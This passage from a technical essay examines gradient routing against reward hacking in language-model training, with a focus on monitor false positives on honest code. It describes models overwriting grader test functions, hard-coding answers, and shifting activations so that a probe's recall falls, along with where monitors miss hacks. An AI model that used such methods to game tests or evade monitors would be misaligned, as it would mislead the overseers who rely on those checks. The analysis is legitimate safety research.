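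If the unusual method starts at 60% of correct attempts and the ordinary one at 40%, the unusual method wins without a monitor because it is more common. With flag rates of 40% and 2%, the unflagged shares are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the unusual method and 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.392 for the ordinary one. The ordinary method therefore becomes more common, which increases its advantage in the next batch. The unusual method would have needed a starting share above 62% to win. The monitor changes which method wins as well as how quickly, even though it flags fewer than half of the unusual solutions.

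Routing interrupts this loop because both adapters are active when the model generates ordinary attempts, and the doubled quarantine update keeps flagged methods growing at about their normal pace. In the same example, the unusual method would still spread during training. Once it reached 90% of correct attempts, its unflagged episodes would make up 54% of correct attempts, compared with 9.8% for the ordinary method. The retained parameters would then be trained on many of these episodes, though inoculation or absorption could still make each one less effective. Routing would not help a method that starts at 10% in this way, because the competition between methods already works against it. It also would not help a method that is flagged 100% of the time, which has no unflagged episodes however common it becomes.

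Compounding can return in three ways. The first is through anchor episodes, where a method the retained adapter has rarely learned will rarely appear.

Developers may also train in several rounds, each starting from the last deployed model. If every round passes on the mixture of unflagged honest work, the odds of the unusual method shrink by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.98 each time. Its share falls from 10% to 6.4%, then to 4.0%, and drops below 1% after five rounds. (This assumes that the model reproduces the mixture exactly, and that the flag rates stay the same.)

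The third way is through the monitor, which will learn that unusual methods are suspicious if developers retrain it on its own past flags. Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when label errors depend on the example, a classifier trained only on noisy labels has an unavoidable error proportional to the average noise rate, unless it has clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. More flags from the same monitor won't fix its treatment of lookup tables, so someone has to check a sample of the tables independently.

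The rates may change even without retraining. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. That measurement came from outside reinforcement learning, but it is a reason to remeasure flag rates as training proceeds.

### The case for a strict threshold

Most monitors give each episode a score, and developers choose how high the score must be for the episode to be flagged. A strict threshold flags only the episodes that look most like hacks, so it produces fewer false positives but misses more hacks.

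The argument for strictness under routing is that false positives are harder to repair than missed hacks. Absorption may keep most of what the model learns from a missed hack out of the retained parameters. In *Beyond Data Filtering*'s language-removal experiment, the largest model learned no more than 2% as much from unlabeled target text as an ordinary model would have, even when 40% of the target text was unlabeled. A false positive has no comparable remedy, because nothing moves what the model learned from it back into the retained parameters. The paper's routing scheme fits this reasoning, because it labels examples for quarantine only when the classifier is confident and leaves uncertain ones unlabeled.

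The table compares the earlier monitor with a strict one that has 50% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. The strict monitor's figures are invented for illustration.

| Per 1,000 episodes | Missed hacks, original | Missed hacks, strict | Honest episodes flagged, original | Honest episodes flagged, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate 2% | 2 | 10 | 49 | 5 |
| Hack rate 38% | 38 | 190 | 31 | 3 |

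Early in the run, strictness saves 44 honest episodes and misses 8 more hacks. Later it saves 28 and misses 152 more. If only 2% of the learning from missed hacks reached the retained parameters, those 152 would count as about three, and strictness would still be worthwhile. If an honest episode and a hack are weighted equally, strictness stops being worthwhile when leakage passes about 18%. That break-even point should be lower in practice, because a learned hack usually does more harm than a missing honest trick. The 2% figure comes from small text models trained from scratch, so it may be far too low for GRAFT.

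Given these numbers, it may be better to start with a strict threshold and relax it as hacks spread. But it is hard to tell from the flag rate when they have spread. The original monitor flags 6.7% of episodes when the hack rate is 2%, and a run with no hacks and a false-positive rate of 6.7% would have the same flag rate. Developers would need to inspect some flagged episodes to tell the two apart.

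Advice from research on noisy rewards is easy to misapply here. Gupta and Joshi report an unresolved disagreement over whether practitioners should favour a verifier's J or its precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct. A hack monitor improves the equivalent figure by missing fewer hacks, so "favour precision" would be advice against a strict threshold for flagging. In the code experiments by Rad and colleagues, with J held at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader. When errors enter the reward, letting bad work through therefore lowers the score somewhat more than rejecting good work. The case for a strict threshold under routing depends on absorption being strong enough to reverse that difference.

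A strict threshold may also mainly protect honest episodes that use ordinary methods, leaving many unusual ones flagged. It works best when the monitor ranks real hacks above honest episodes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that a correct ranking can survive many kinds of example-dependent noise, but an honest lookup table may well score higher than a subtle hack. Raising the threshold would then unflag the hack first. If a higher threshold cut the flag rate from 2% to 0.1% for ordinary methods and from 40% to 30% for unusual ones, the overall false-positive rate would fall from 5.8% to 3.1%. Unusual methods' share of the unflagged honest work would rise only from 6.4% to 7.2%.

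A second check on flagged episodes could help more. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar check for mathematics, in which a small language model re-examines answers rejected by a rigid rule, since the rule rejects some valid ones. For routing, a reviewer that cleared 80% of the wrongly flagged episodes and mistakenly cleared 10% of the flagged hacks would raise precision at a 2% hack rate from 27% to 62%, while reading only 6.7% of all episodes. The benefit shrinks if the reviewer shares the monitor's biases, which is likely when both are language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were together worth about two independent votes.

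### What a strict monitor can miss

Recall varies between kinds of hack, just as the false-positive rate varies between honest methods. A monitor with 50% recall might catch half of every kind, or all of one kind and none of another. If it catches some of every kind, the quarantined parameters receive flagged examples of every kind they are supposed to absorb. If it misses a kind entirely, they have to generalise to it from the kind that was flagged. A strict threshold makes this more likely because it excludes the subtler kinds first.

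What the quarantine adapter learns from detected hacks sometimes generalises to other hacks. After training a model on the arithmetic game, Ward and colleagues tested it on LeetCode problems, where it could hard-code the answers to the visible tests, which was impossible in the game. It did so on 30.8% of attempts with the adapter attached and 7.6% with it removed, compared with 8.8% for the base model. But they note that GRAFT could fail if the learning from detected hacks doesn't extend to undetected ones, because deleting the adapter wouldn't remove those. Generalisation this broad can also put honest tables at risk, because a quarantine adapter that already favours hard-coded answers might absorb some of the learning from an honest table even if the monitor never flags one.

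A kind of hack that the monitor never flags can also become common even if it is rare at first. When Egashira and colleagues' grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended near zero, although few of its early answers had triggered the error. Gupta and Joshi report that when such an error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it because the reward was too unreliable. GRAFT lacks that protection because a flagged hack keeps its full reward. If the monitor never flags a kind of hack, GRAFT relies on what the quarantined parameters have learned from other kinds.

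Developers could instead combine several strict detectors, one for each kind of hack they know about, but the false positives would add up. Ten detectors that each independently flag 0.5% of honest episodes would together flag about 4.9%, close to the original monitor's 5%. If their errors overlap more than chance would predict, the total is lower, but the overlap will consist of honest programs that look suspicious in several ways.

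## How often detectors flag honest code

The worked examples assumed a 5% false-positive rate. Measured rates for several detectors on coding episodes range from under 1% to almost 40%, depending largely on the threshold and data used. Many papers omit the false-positive rate and report a summary score instead, but detectors with the same score can have very different false-positive rates.

### Probes and judges on LeetCode problems

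The most complete figures come from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the model replace the grader's `run_tests()` function with its own. The environment automatically labels an episode a hack if the program passes the model's own `run_tests()` but fails the real tests, and a non-hack otherwise.

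The researchers trained one probe on episodes from this same environment, which developers could do only if they already had examples of the hack they wanted to catch. They trained another on general examples of deceptive behaviour, such as sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. They also had four language models score each program from 0 to 10, using a prompt that described the grading but not the loophole.

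| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of episodes are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on this environment | 92.1% | About 5% | About 26% |
| Deception probe, set to 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 25% |
| Deception probe, set to 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Deception probe, set to 10% | 88% | 39.7% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 28% |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67.0% | 4.2% | 25% |
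| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87.1% | 4.7% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 84.2% | 11.1% | 13% |

The last column applies the precision formula from the previous section. The first probe's false-positive rate is also calculated, from its published precision, recall and accuracy. Its published precision was 91.8% on a test set where between 37% and 40% of episodes were hacks. At a hack rate of 2%, about three in four of its flags would fall on honest work, and no detector in the table would have a precision above 28%.

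Wong and colleagues set the deception probe's thresholds on deception data, aiming for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On LeetCode programs, the 1% threshold stayed at its target rate, but the 5% threshold flagged almost twice as many honest episodes as intended, and the 10% threshold flagged four times as many. A developer with only the deception data could not have predicted these results.

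At its strict 1% setting, the real monitor caught only 13% of hacks with a 0.8% false-positive rate, while the hypothetical strict monitor in the previous section caught 50% with a 0.5% rate. The strict setting could still be worthwhile here because the 5% setting is so poor. At a hack rate of 38%, moving from the 5% setting to the 1% setting would avoid flagging about 55 honest episodes per 1,000 episodes and miss about 144 more hacks. By the earlier accounting, that is worthwhile if less than 38% of the learning from missed hacks reaches the retained parameters. But that accounting leaves out how little the quarantine adapter would have to learn from, since the monitor would send it only about one hack in eight.

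The judges' rates probably look slightly better than they should, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure the rates. The judges also give whole-number scores, which leaves few thresholds to choose from, and none of them reached the 5% target for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The other thresholds had to be low to catch enough hacks. Qwen's was 3 out of 10 and Kimi's was 1. The scoring guide describes a 3 as a response that addresses the task but has "minor elements that seem tailored to the evaluation". At these thresholds, a judge can flag a program that it rates as a real attempt. The honest table of nine numbers seems likely to be flagged, although the researchers didn't test anything like it.

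### What accuracy and AUC leave out

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest episode. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a developer can't use it to work out how many honest episodes a particular threshold will flag. The deception probe has an AUC of 0.84 in all three of its rows. Accuracy doesn't show how many honest episodes are flagged either. It was 67% at the 1% setting and 70% at the 10% setting, although the 10% setting flagged about fifty times as many honest episodes.

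A detector can have a high AUC and still flag every honest solution that uses a particular method. Suppose 3% of honest episodes use lookup tables, and the detector scores these above every hack and all other honest episodes below every hack. Its AUC is 0.97, but any threshold low enough to catch a single hack also flags every honest episode that uses a lookup table.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for a language model judge of agents working in a computer terminal, and 0.92 when the judge can't read the agents' reasoning. The dataset has 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate solutions from three frontier models. The researchers prompted agents to produce the hacks, while the legitimate solutions come from agents that weren't told to cheat, so these AUCs mainly show that the judge can separate hacks from ordinary work.

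*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the same dataset as including attempts in which an agent was told to hack but solved the task legitimately. This group is more useful for this question because some of the solutions may look suspicious despite being correct, so a false-positive rate on them alone would be informative. The paper also measures the share of hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate, which is a better measure than AUC alone.

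Ward and colleagues excluded these legitimate solutions from the supervised training set they built from Terminal Wrench. To evaluate the trained models, they used gpt-5.4-nano as a judge and counted an episode as a hack if the judge scored it at least 0.8 out of 1. They calibrated the judge's prompt on 19 known hacks and 150 other labelled episodes but did not report precision, recall or a false-positive rate. Even if all 150 had been honest and the judge had flagged none, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2%.

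This judge measured results and played no part in routing, but its mistakes could still hide how routing affects honest methods. The evaluation counted a solution as correct only if it passed the grader and the judge didn't flag it. If an unusual honest method survived the deletion of the quarantine adapter but the judge mistook it for a hack, the evaluation would count it as a failure.

Wu and Tang (2026) report in *From Rebound to Remedy* that a detector based on a model's internal activations reached an AUC of 97 out of 100. They averaged the differences between paired sentences, one describing an illegitimate shortcut and the other an honest approach, to find a direction that represents taking shortcuts. Similar directions for traits such as verbosity and formality scored 51 to 57, so the detector isn't just detecting writing style.

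They use no fixed threshold. Instead, an episode loses reward if its shortcut score is above the average for its group. At the strength used in their main experiments, the published formula for the more effective version subtracts between one and two times the reward from every such episode, and subtracts more the further its score is above the average. Some episodes are above average in any group whose scores vary, so in a group with no hacks, roughly half of the honest solutions could end up with a negative reward. (Training in an environment without the loophole gave almost the same coding performance with this penalty as without it, which would make sense if the penalties fell on honest solutions more or less at random.)

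### Rules, held-out tests and gradients

A detector based on a fixed rule has no score to calibrate, but it can still flag honest code. Gabor and colleagues compared three detection methods on programming problems: a language model judge, a check for edits to the test files, and extra tests that the agent couldn't read. They also reviewed episodes by hand. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests improved detection very little. The judge's success may not hold for honest solutions that look like hacks, because those cases are ambiguous.

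Held-out tests have a more basic flaw, which EleutherAI documents in *Investigating reward hacking*. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and gave each problem a weak grader and a secure one. It measured hacking by the difference between the two rewards, but an honest program with a bug can also pass the weak grader and fail the secure one. Such programs accounted for many of the apparent hacks in the training run the group describes. EleutherAI gives no rate, but notes that newer versions of the dataset have fewer of these cases.

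Flags on buggy but honest programs are false positives, since the model tried to do the task and exploited nothing. Under routing, they do less harm than flagging the nine-number table would, because part of what the retained parameters fail to learn from a buggy program is wrong. But they also fail to learn whatever was right about the program, which could be most of it.

Researchers can also get reliable labels by planting opportunities to hack. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) modifies a suite of 89 terminal tasks so that agents can use a hidden solution or read the tests, and it records only these planted hacks. If researchers treated every unrecorded episode as honest, a detector that correctly flagged some other exploit would be counted as making a false positive, and its measured false positive rate would be too high.

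*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses a newer, gradient-based approach. It calculates the gradient that each response would produce in a set of small adapters, compresses it into a short vector, and groups similar vectors together. A few representative responses from each group determine the label for the whole group. This could mislabel honest solutions that use rare methods. If an honest solution's table produces a gradient similar to that of a hard-coded hack, the solution will probably join the hack's group, and the few responses chosen for inspection are unlikely to include it.

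Combining datasets doesn't remove these differences in labelling. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines nine datasets with 72,384 rows in total. Some include hand-reviewed honest runs, and others include honest answers written to match the format of the hacks. In at least one dataset, the hacks and honest episodes come from different prompts. A detector might then do well by telling the tasks apart, and its false-positive rate might not hold in training, where the same problem can get both honest and dishonest attempts.

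### Honest code that looks like a hack

Wong and colleagues give one false-positive rate for all non-hacks, with no breakdown by programming method. Their test set had about 1,000 non-hacks, too few to measure the rate precisely for rare methods. A method used in 1% of them would appear about ten times. If a judge flagged four of the ten, the method's true flag rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

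They did study which features of a hack made the Qwen judge more likely to catch it. Some of the same features are common in programs from training runs without the loophole:

| Feature of the response | Correlation with the judge catching a hack | Frequency in runs without the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that the code is broken, incomplete or inefficient | 0.17 | 7.4% |
| Ends with a paragraph of doubts about the code | 0.14 | 5.5% |
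| Has far more comments than code | 0.08 | 14.0% |
| Refers to a known solution or algorithm | 0.07 | 2.9% |
| Imports a library inside the function | 0.07 | 10.7% |

These correlations are weak, and the researchers measured them only on hacks. If the judge reacts to the features themselves, it would also be more likely to flag honest programs that have them, but this is an inference. This bias would be unfortunate because the first two features are often signs of candour.

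With that caution, honest programs that resemble hacks can be sorted by what is likely to mislead the detector.

**Tables and special cases.** A detector can flag honest code that stores answers instead of computing them. A model that submits the nine-number table might well add a comment that these are the known values for the problem, which is close to the fourth feature above. The definitions of hard-coding in Gabor and colleagues and in Gomez classify such a table differently, so two judges with different prompts could also disagree about it.

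In Wong and colleagues' environment, a model can write a correct solution and also define its own test function, `run_tests()`. The prompt mentions a function with that name but doesn't show it, so the model might add one to be helpful. It might equally be trying to cheat and have solved the problem anyway, and the finished code may be identical in both cases.

A rule that flags every edit to a test file will flag an agent that corrects a mistaken expected value as well as one that deletes the test. Defective tasks aren't rare. In the version of Terminal Bench that *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* builds on, 28 of the 89 tasks were revised after a community review. These revisions don't show how often agents make honest repairs.

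**Unexpected library calls.** A library function can do in one line what the exercise expects the programmer to build. One of the prompts that Wong and colleagues publish asks for the median of two sorted lists, and Python has a function for medians:

```python
def findMedianSortedArrays(nums1, nums2):
    from statistics import median
    return median(nums1 + nums2)
```

The code in this example returns the right answer for every allowed input. It also contains almost no visible work and has the import inside the function.

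Wu and Tang's detector might wrongly flag shortcuts that the specification allows. For example, a small limit on the input can make a simple method as good as a clever one. Their example sentences contrast cheating a measure with doing the job properly, but honest and dishonest shortcuts both save effort, and the detector's direction may partly represent saving effort.

**Honest bugs** have the clearest recorded example, which comes from EleutherAI's weak and secure graders. The other types in this list are inferred mostly from how the detectors work, because the published error rates aren't broken down by program.

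### When the label itself is in dispute

The median program is hard to judge because the problem statement also asks for a running time that grows with the logarithm of the total length of the lists. The program uses Python's median function, which sorts all the numbers first. With at most 2,000 numbers, the difference is too small to matter in practice, and a test that checks only answers won't detect it. Whether a flag on this program is a false positive depends on what the developers intended the tests to measure. If they wanted only correct medians, the program is honest, but if they wanted the model to learn the faster algorithm, it arguably takes advantage of tests that don't check the running time.

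The nine-number table breaks no stated requirement. A developer who objects to it could easily add a sentence asking for a general algorithm, and flagging the table would then be correct.

Wong and colleagues label a correct program that replaces the grader as a non-hack, so a judge that flags it is counted as making a false positive. Many developers would agree with the judge, since they might not want to deploy a model that overwrites graders even when its answers are right. The researchers also found that removing only strictly defined hacks still let hacking take over in four of ten training runs. A broader label that counted these programs as hacks would lower the measured false-positive rate without any change to the judge, but it would also deliberately send correct solutions to the quarantine.

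The label can also apply to a fairly innocent program. Suppose a model writes a solution with a subtle bug, adds a `run_tests()` function that checks only the examples in the problem statement, and passes its own checks. That meets the definition of a hack. The researchers list checking only those examples as one of the hacking behaviours they observed, and it probably is one in a model that has learned to exploit the grader. In an untrained model, though, it could be ordinary, slightly careless programming.

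What counts as a hack is also debatable in terminal tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* treats reading the tests as a hack, but programmers often read tests to find out what format a program should produce. Terminal Wrench groups serious exploits with non-serious hacks, so a detector that ignores the non-serious hacks loses recall even if its developers wouldn't mind them.

In one of Ward and colleagues' toy environments, a model answers addition questions and earns extra reward for words such as "indeed" and "exactly", which the researchers define as the hack. The starting model already used these words in 14.7% of its attempts, before training could have taught it that they earned extra reward. A monitor that flagged these attempts would have perfect precision under the experiment's definition, even though the model was not trying to exploit the reward.

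A detector's false-positive rate means little without the definition of a reward hack used to measure it. For routing, it is probably most useful to define a hack as a program the developers would not want the deployed model to write again. Existing labels only approximate this definition. Researchers could measure a detector against both a strict and a broad label, and the difference between the two error rates would show how much of the error comes from disagreement about the rules.

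### Error rates during training

Even a well-measured false positive rate describes only the episodes in the validation set. The loosest setting of Wong and colleagues' deception probe was meant to flag 10% of honest episodes, but it flagged 39.7% on held-out LeetCode problems. At the start of one training run with this setting, the monitor flagged about 60% of episodes, and every flag was a false positive because the model never hacked in that run. The held-out episodes came partly from models that had already learned to hack, which may be why they did not predict how often the probe would flag an untrained model's work.

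A falling flag rate can mean that a monitor is missing more hacks rather than becoming more accurate. By the end of the run, the monitor flagged almost nothing. Each flag had reduced the model's reward, and the model's internal activations had shifted so that the probe no longer reacted to them. When the researchers then tested the probe on known hacks, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%.

A judge's accuracy can also change during training. According to Wong and colleagues, all four judges performed similarly before training, but the performance of the more capable ones fell less during it. In three runs where the model trained against the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of the other three judges, which weren't used in the training, fell by 30% to 34%. The paper attributes these drops to hacks becoming harder to detect, for example because the model added explanations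 or printed test results. Since the figures measure accuracy, they don't show whether the judges also flagged more honest work.

These changes happened under penalties, and routing should behave differently. In GRAFT's ordinary episodes, a flag carries no penalty, so the model is under no direct pressure to avoid the probe. This protects recall but also removes the pressure that reduced false positives. A monitor that flags 60% of honest episodes at the start of a GRAFT run might continue to do so. In a batch of 1,024 ordinary episodes with no hacks, about 614 honest attempts would then train only the quarantine adapter, compared with about 102 at the probe's 10% target.

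## Supervised routing experiments with wrong labels

In supervised training the text is fixed in advance, so researchers can know what every document contains, mislabel some of the documents on purpose and measure the damage. The experiments in this section route topics, such as Spanish or biology, in language models trained from scratch, which is quite different from routing programming methods in a pretrained model. But they measure things that can't be predicted from the update rule alone, such as how strong absorption can be and how well a model recovers after the deletion.

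### A middle group for doubtful text

A classifier that must label every document as wanted or unwanted has to guess when it is unsure, and some of its guesses send harmless text to the quarantine. *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced a version of gradient routing, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), that sorts the training text into three groups instead of two:

| Group | Quarantine parameters while the model reads the text | Update to retained parameters | Update to quarantine parameters |
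|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently unwanted | On | None | Normal |
| Unlabelled | On | Normal | Normal |
| Confidently wanted | Off | Normal | None |

The unlabelled group is meant for text that the classifier is unsure about.

GRAFT treats flagged, unflagged and anchor episodes in much the same three ways as SGTM, except that it doubles the update for flagged ones. But its monitor has a single threshold, and an episode that scores just over it goes to the quarantine. Under SGTM's rule, an honest lookup table or a hack with an intermediate score would join the middle group and train both sets of parameters. For the quarantine, the three-way split therefore works like the strict threshold discussed earlier. It also adds a second threshold at the other end to pick out text safe enough to train the model as it will be deployed.

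The published experiments didn't test this sorting by confidence. In the bilingual experiment, the researchers assigned text by its true language and then divided the English at random between the second and third groups. In the Wikipedia experiment, they labeled each article with the category that got the highest classifier score, however narrow the margin, and quarantined every article labeled biology. An article on antibiotics that scored slightly higher for biology than for medicine would have gone entirely into quarantine. The three-way split is a sensible way to protect doubtful cases, but these results don't show how many it would save.

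### English stories in the Spanish quarantine

An appendix to *Beyond Data Filtering* varies both the share of missing labels and the rate of false positives across their full range. The forum post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* overlooks this appendix. It argues that routing needs a high-precision classifier, and says that nobody had tested this and that earlier papers on gradient routing varied only the share of missing labels. This fairly describes the papers' main experiments.

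The appendix uses the paper's bilingual setup. A model with 64 million parameters is trained for one pass on 1.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of simple children's stories. Half of the stories are in English and half are their Spanish translations. The aim is to remove the model's Spanish and keep its English. The quarantine consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer.

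For each combination of recall and false-positive rate, the researchers simulated a classifier by building the three groups directly:

- **Confidently unwanted:** the share of Spanish stories given by the recall, plus the share of English stories given by the false-positive rate.
- **Unlabelled:** the remaining Spanish and English stories.
- **Confidently wanted:** a fixed 10% of the English stories, always correctly labelled.

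They compared SGTM with data filtering, which drops the first group and trains once on the rest. When the filter has many false positives, the model therefore also trains for fewer steps.

The appendix reports the results as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the two methods. SGTM had a higher loss than filtering on English across most of the grid, and the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse. On Spanish, SGTM removed more than filtering at every recall below 100%, and its advantage was especially large between 40% and 80%.

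The narrowing gap suggests that wrong labels hurt routing no more than they hurt filtering, but it doesn't show that they did little harm. Filtering loses the same mislabelled English stories, so both models can get worse while the difference between them shrinks. Measuring the harm from false positives would require comparing SGTM at each false-positive rate with SGTM at zero, which the appendix doesn't do.

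Quarantining harmless text by mistake also lost less in this test than it would in GRAFT, where a flagged honest episode trains none of the parameters that the deployed model keeps. In the bilingual experiments, the embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers) learned from all the text, including the quarantined group, and were not deleted. With 50,257 tokens and 512 numbers for each, the table holds about 25.7 million of the model's 64 million parameters. An English story sent to the quarantine by mistake could therefore still train 40% of the model.

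Precision in the bilingual experiment was much higher than it would be early in a reinforcement learning run, when hacks are rare. Half of the stories were Spanish, so a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 95%. The same error rates give a precision of 27% when only 2% of episodes are hacks. For precision to be that low in the bilingual experiment, the classifier would have to flag English stories 2.7 times as often as Spanish ones. The grid includes classifiers like this, which do worse than chance, but it has no equivalent of a reasonably good monitor whose flags are mostly wrong because hacks are rare.

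The errors were also unrelated to what the stories were about. Ward and colleagues describe the noise in earlier routing experiments as random and their own monitors' errors as systematic blind spots. Those blind spots are missed hacks, but false positives can be systematic too. Random mistakes do little damage because the English stories that escape the quarantine teach the same things.

An experiment would better imitate the lookup-table problem if it quarantined every English story on one topic, such as dragons, and then measured the loss on those stories alone. The average loss across all English stories would barely change, so it would not reveal the problem.

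### How much unlabelled text still teaches

The main bilingual experiments varied only the missing labels, so they provide indirect evidence about false positives, by measuring absorption. The researchers left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it the retained parameters learned. They first trained ordinary models on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted the loss on Spanish against the amount of Spanish. They then used this curve to find the amount of Spanish that corresponded to the SGTM model's loss after the deletion. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount left unlabelled.

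When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model read about 144 million Spanish tokens without routing. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is 965,000 ÷ 144 million, or about 0.7%. Across unlabelled shares of up to 40%, this model's leakage ranged from 0.5% to the 2% quoted earlier. Under data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

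These figures may be somewhat too low because the researchers measured leakage without adjusting the model's output probabilities after deleting the quarantined parameters. They usually made this adjustment because the deletion can make some words extremely improbable and exaggerate how much the model has forgotten. They skipped it here to simplify the comparison across model sizes.

Leakage this low helps if the unlabelled text is a missed hack, but it would hurt if the text came from an honest method that the quarantine has learned. If a monitor flags such a method 60% of the time and leakage is 2%, as it was for Spanish, the retained parameters train on the unflagged 40% of episodes but learn only as much as they normally would from 0.8% of the method's episodes. A filter with the same flags would let them learn from the full 40%. Routing and filtering do almost the same thing to a flagged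 honest episode in a single update, but over a run with strong absorption, the retained parameters could learn only a fiftieth as much about a frequently flagged method under routing as under filtering.

That calculation is pessimistic because Spanish is unusually easy to separate. It has many words that never occur in English, and the quarantine could specialise in them. But an honest table shares most of its Python with an honest search, and the pretrained model beneath GRAFT's adapters can already write Python. Leakage for an honest method is therefore probably well above 2%, although these experiments don't measure how far above.

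*Beyond Data Filtering* also looked for absorption in the gradients. The researchers took a bilingual model trained with correct labels, showed it test stories in both languages with no masking, and divided the size of each gradient by the size of the parameters it would change. By this measure, Spanish stories produced larger gradients in the quarantine parameters than in the retained ones, and English stories did the reverse. The quarantine parameters also had much larger gradients for Spanish than for English, which fits the idea that they had come to absorb Spanish.

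The retained parameters fit it less well. Their gradients from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. Based on size alone, they should have learned quite a lot from unlabelled Spanish, yet the leakage was tiny. The researchers suggest that the direction of a gradient matters as well as its size, and leave this for future work. Direction might also explain why Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation in GRAFT's gradients even though GRAFT removed hacks that nobody had flagged.

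The researchers tested four model sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters, and larger models leaked less at every share of unlabelled Spanish. They present this as encouraging, and it is encouraging for removing dangerous knowledge. But if the trend holds for honest methods that a monitor often flags, larger models would also lose those methods more thoroughly.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of the same kind. It studies Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), the pretraining method mentioned earlier, which adds a removable module to a model for each restricted subject. The paper measures performance with a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. For a subject meant to be removed, a lower ratio is better.

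In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters and left half of the training text unlabelled. After they removed all the modules, GRAM's ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering with the same missing labels. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. The labels were missing, not wrong, so the experiment adds evidence for absorption but doesn't measure how much harm a false positive does. The researchers also say they have yet to confirm the absorption explanation.

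### Damage to neighbouring subjects

A quarantine can harm material that no classifier flagged, if that material resembles what the quarantine has learned. The Wikipedia experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* measures this best. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

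They turned each loss into a compute penalty, using scaling laws fitted to ordinary models of four sizes. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. On biology itself, SGTM's penalty was 99% and the filters' were 95% and 96%, so all three removed nearly everything by this measure. On the text that the researchers wanted to keep, the methods differed much more:

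| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative penalties arose because the filtered models used the same amount of computation on less text, so they trained more on the remaining subjects.

SGTM and the weak filter flagged the same articles. The weak filter's 7% is roughly what the neighbouring subjects lose when the biology articles are removed. With SGTM, they lost 31 percentage points more, even though the model was trained on every medicine and chemistry article and none of those was flagged. About half of that difference is a general effect of routing, since SGTM also did 15 points worse than the weak filter on unrelated subjects. The rest is specific to subjects close to biology.

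Absorption would explain this result. A medical article on infections shares much of its vocabulary and many of its facts with biology, so its update may go largely to the quarantine parameters that already handle them. But the result may also be partly intended. If the article explains how a virus copies itself, a model with biology removed should predict it badly. The researchers favor this interpretation. They point out that the SGTM model kept some medical and chemical knowledge that the strict filter removed, and learned less biology from those articles than the model trained with the weak filter. Average loss can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a test on medical questions that need no biology would help.

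The researchers repeated the experiment with military articles as the unwanted subject and history, biography and transport as the neighbours. The trends were much the same, so biology isn't a special case.

For reward hacking, the neighbours are honest programs that look like hacks. Honest lookup tables, for example, would correspond to the medical articles. This somewhat strengthens the earlier worry that a quarantine could absorb what the model learns from honest lookup tables even when the monitor never flags them. The comparison is limited because a subject consists of facts and vocabulary that a model must store somewhere, while a programming method is largely a choice among things the model can already do. A quarantine adapter might learn that choice from a few examples, or it might learn something much narrower, such as overwriting one particular test function.

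Cloud and colleagues' experiment on children's stories had already shown in 2024 that ordinary performance falls as the amount of routed text rises. The size of the drop depends partly on how the mask works. Their version blocks gradients as they pass back through the masked units, which also changes the gradients of earlier layers. SGTM calculates every gradient normally and then discards the ones for the retained parameters. On Wikipedia, the older version finished training with about the same performance as the weak filter had reached after 20% of its run.

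Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off with an adjustable setting. In GRAM, text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module, and it also trains the shared parameters with a probability that the researchers choose. They varied this probability for a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted subjects:

| Chance that restricted text also trains the shared parameters | Compute ratio, ordinary stories | Compute ratio, removed topics |
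|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
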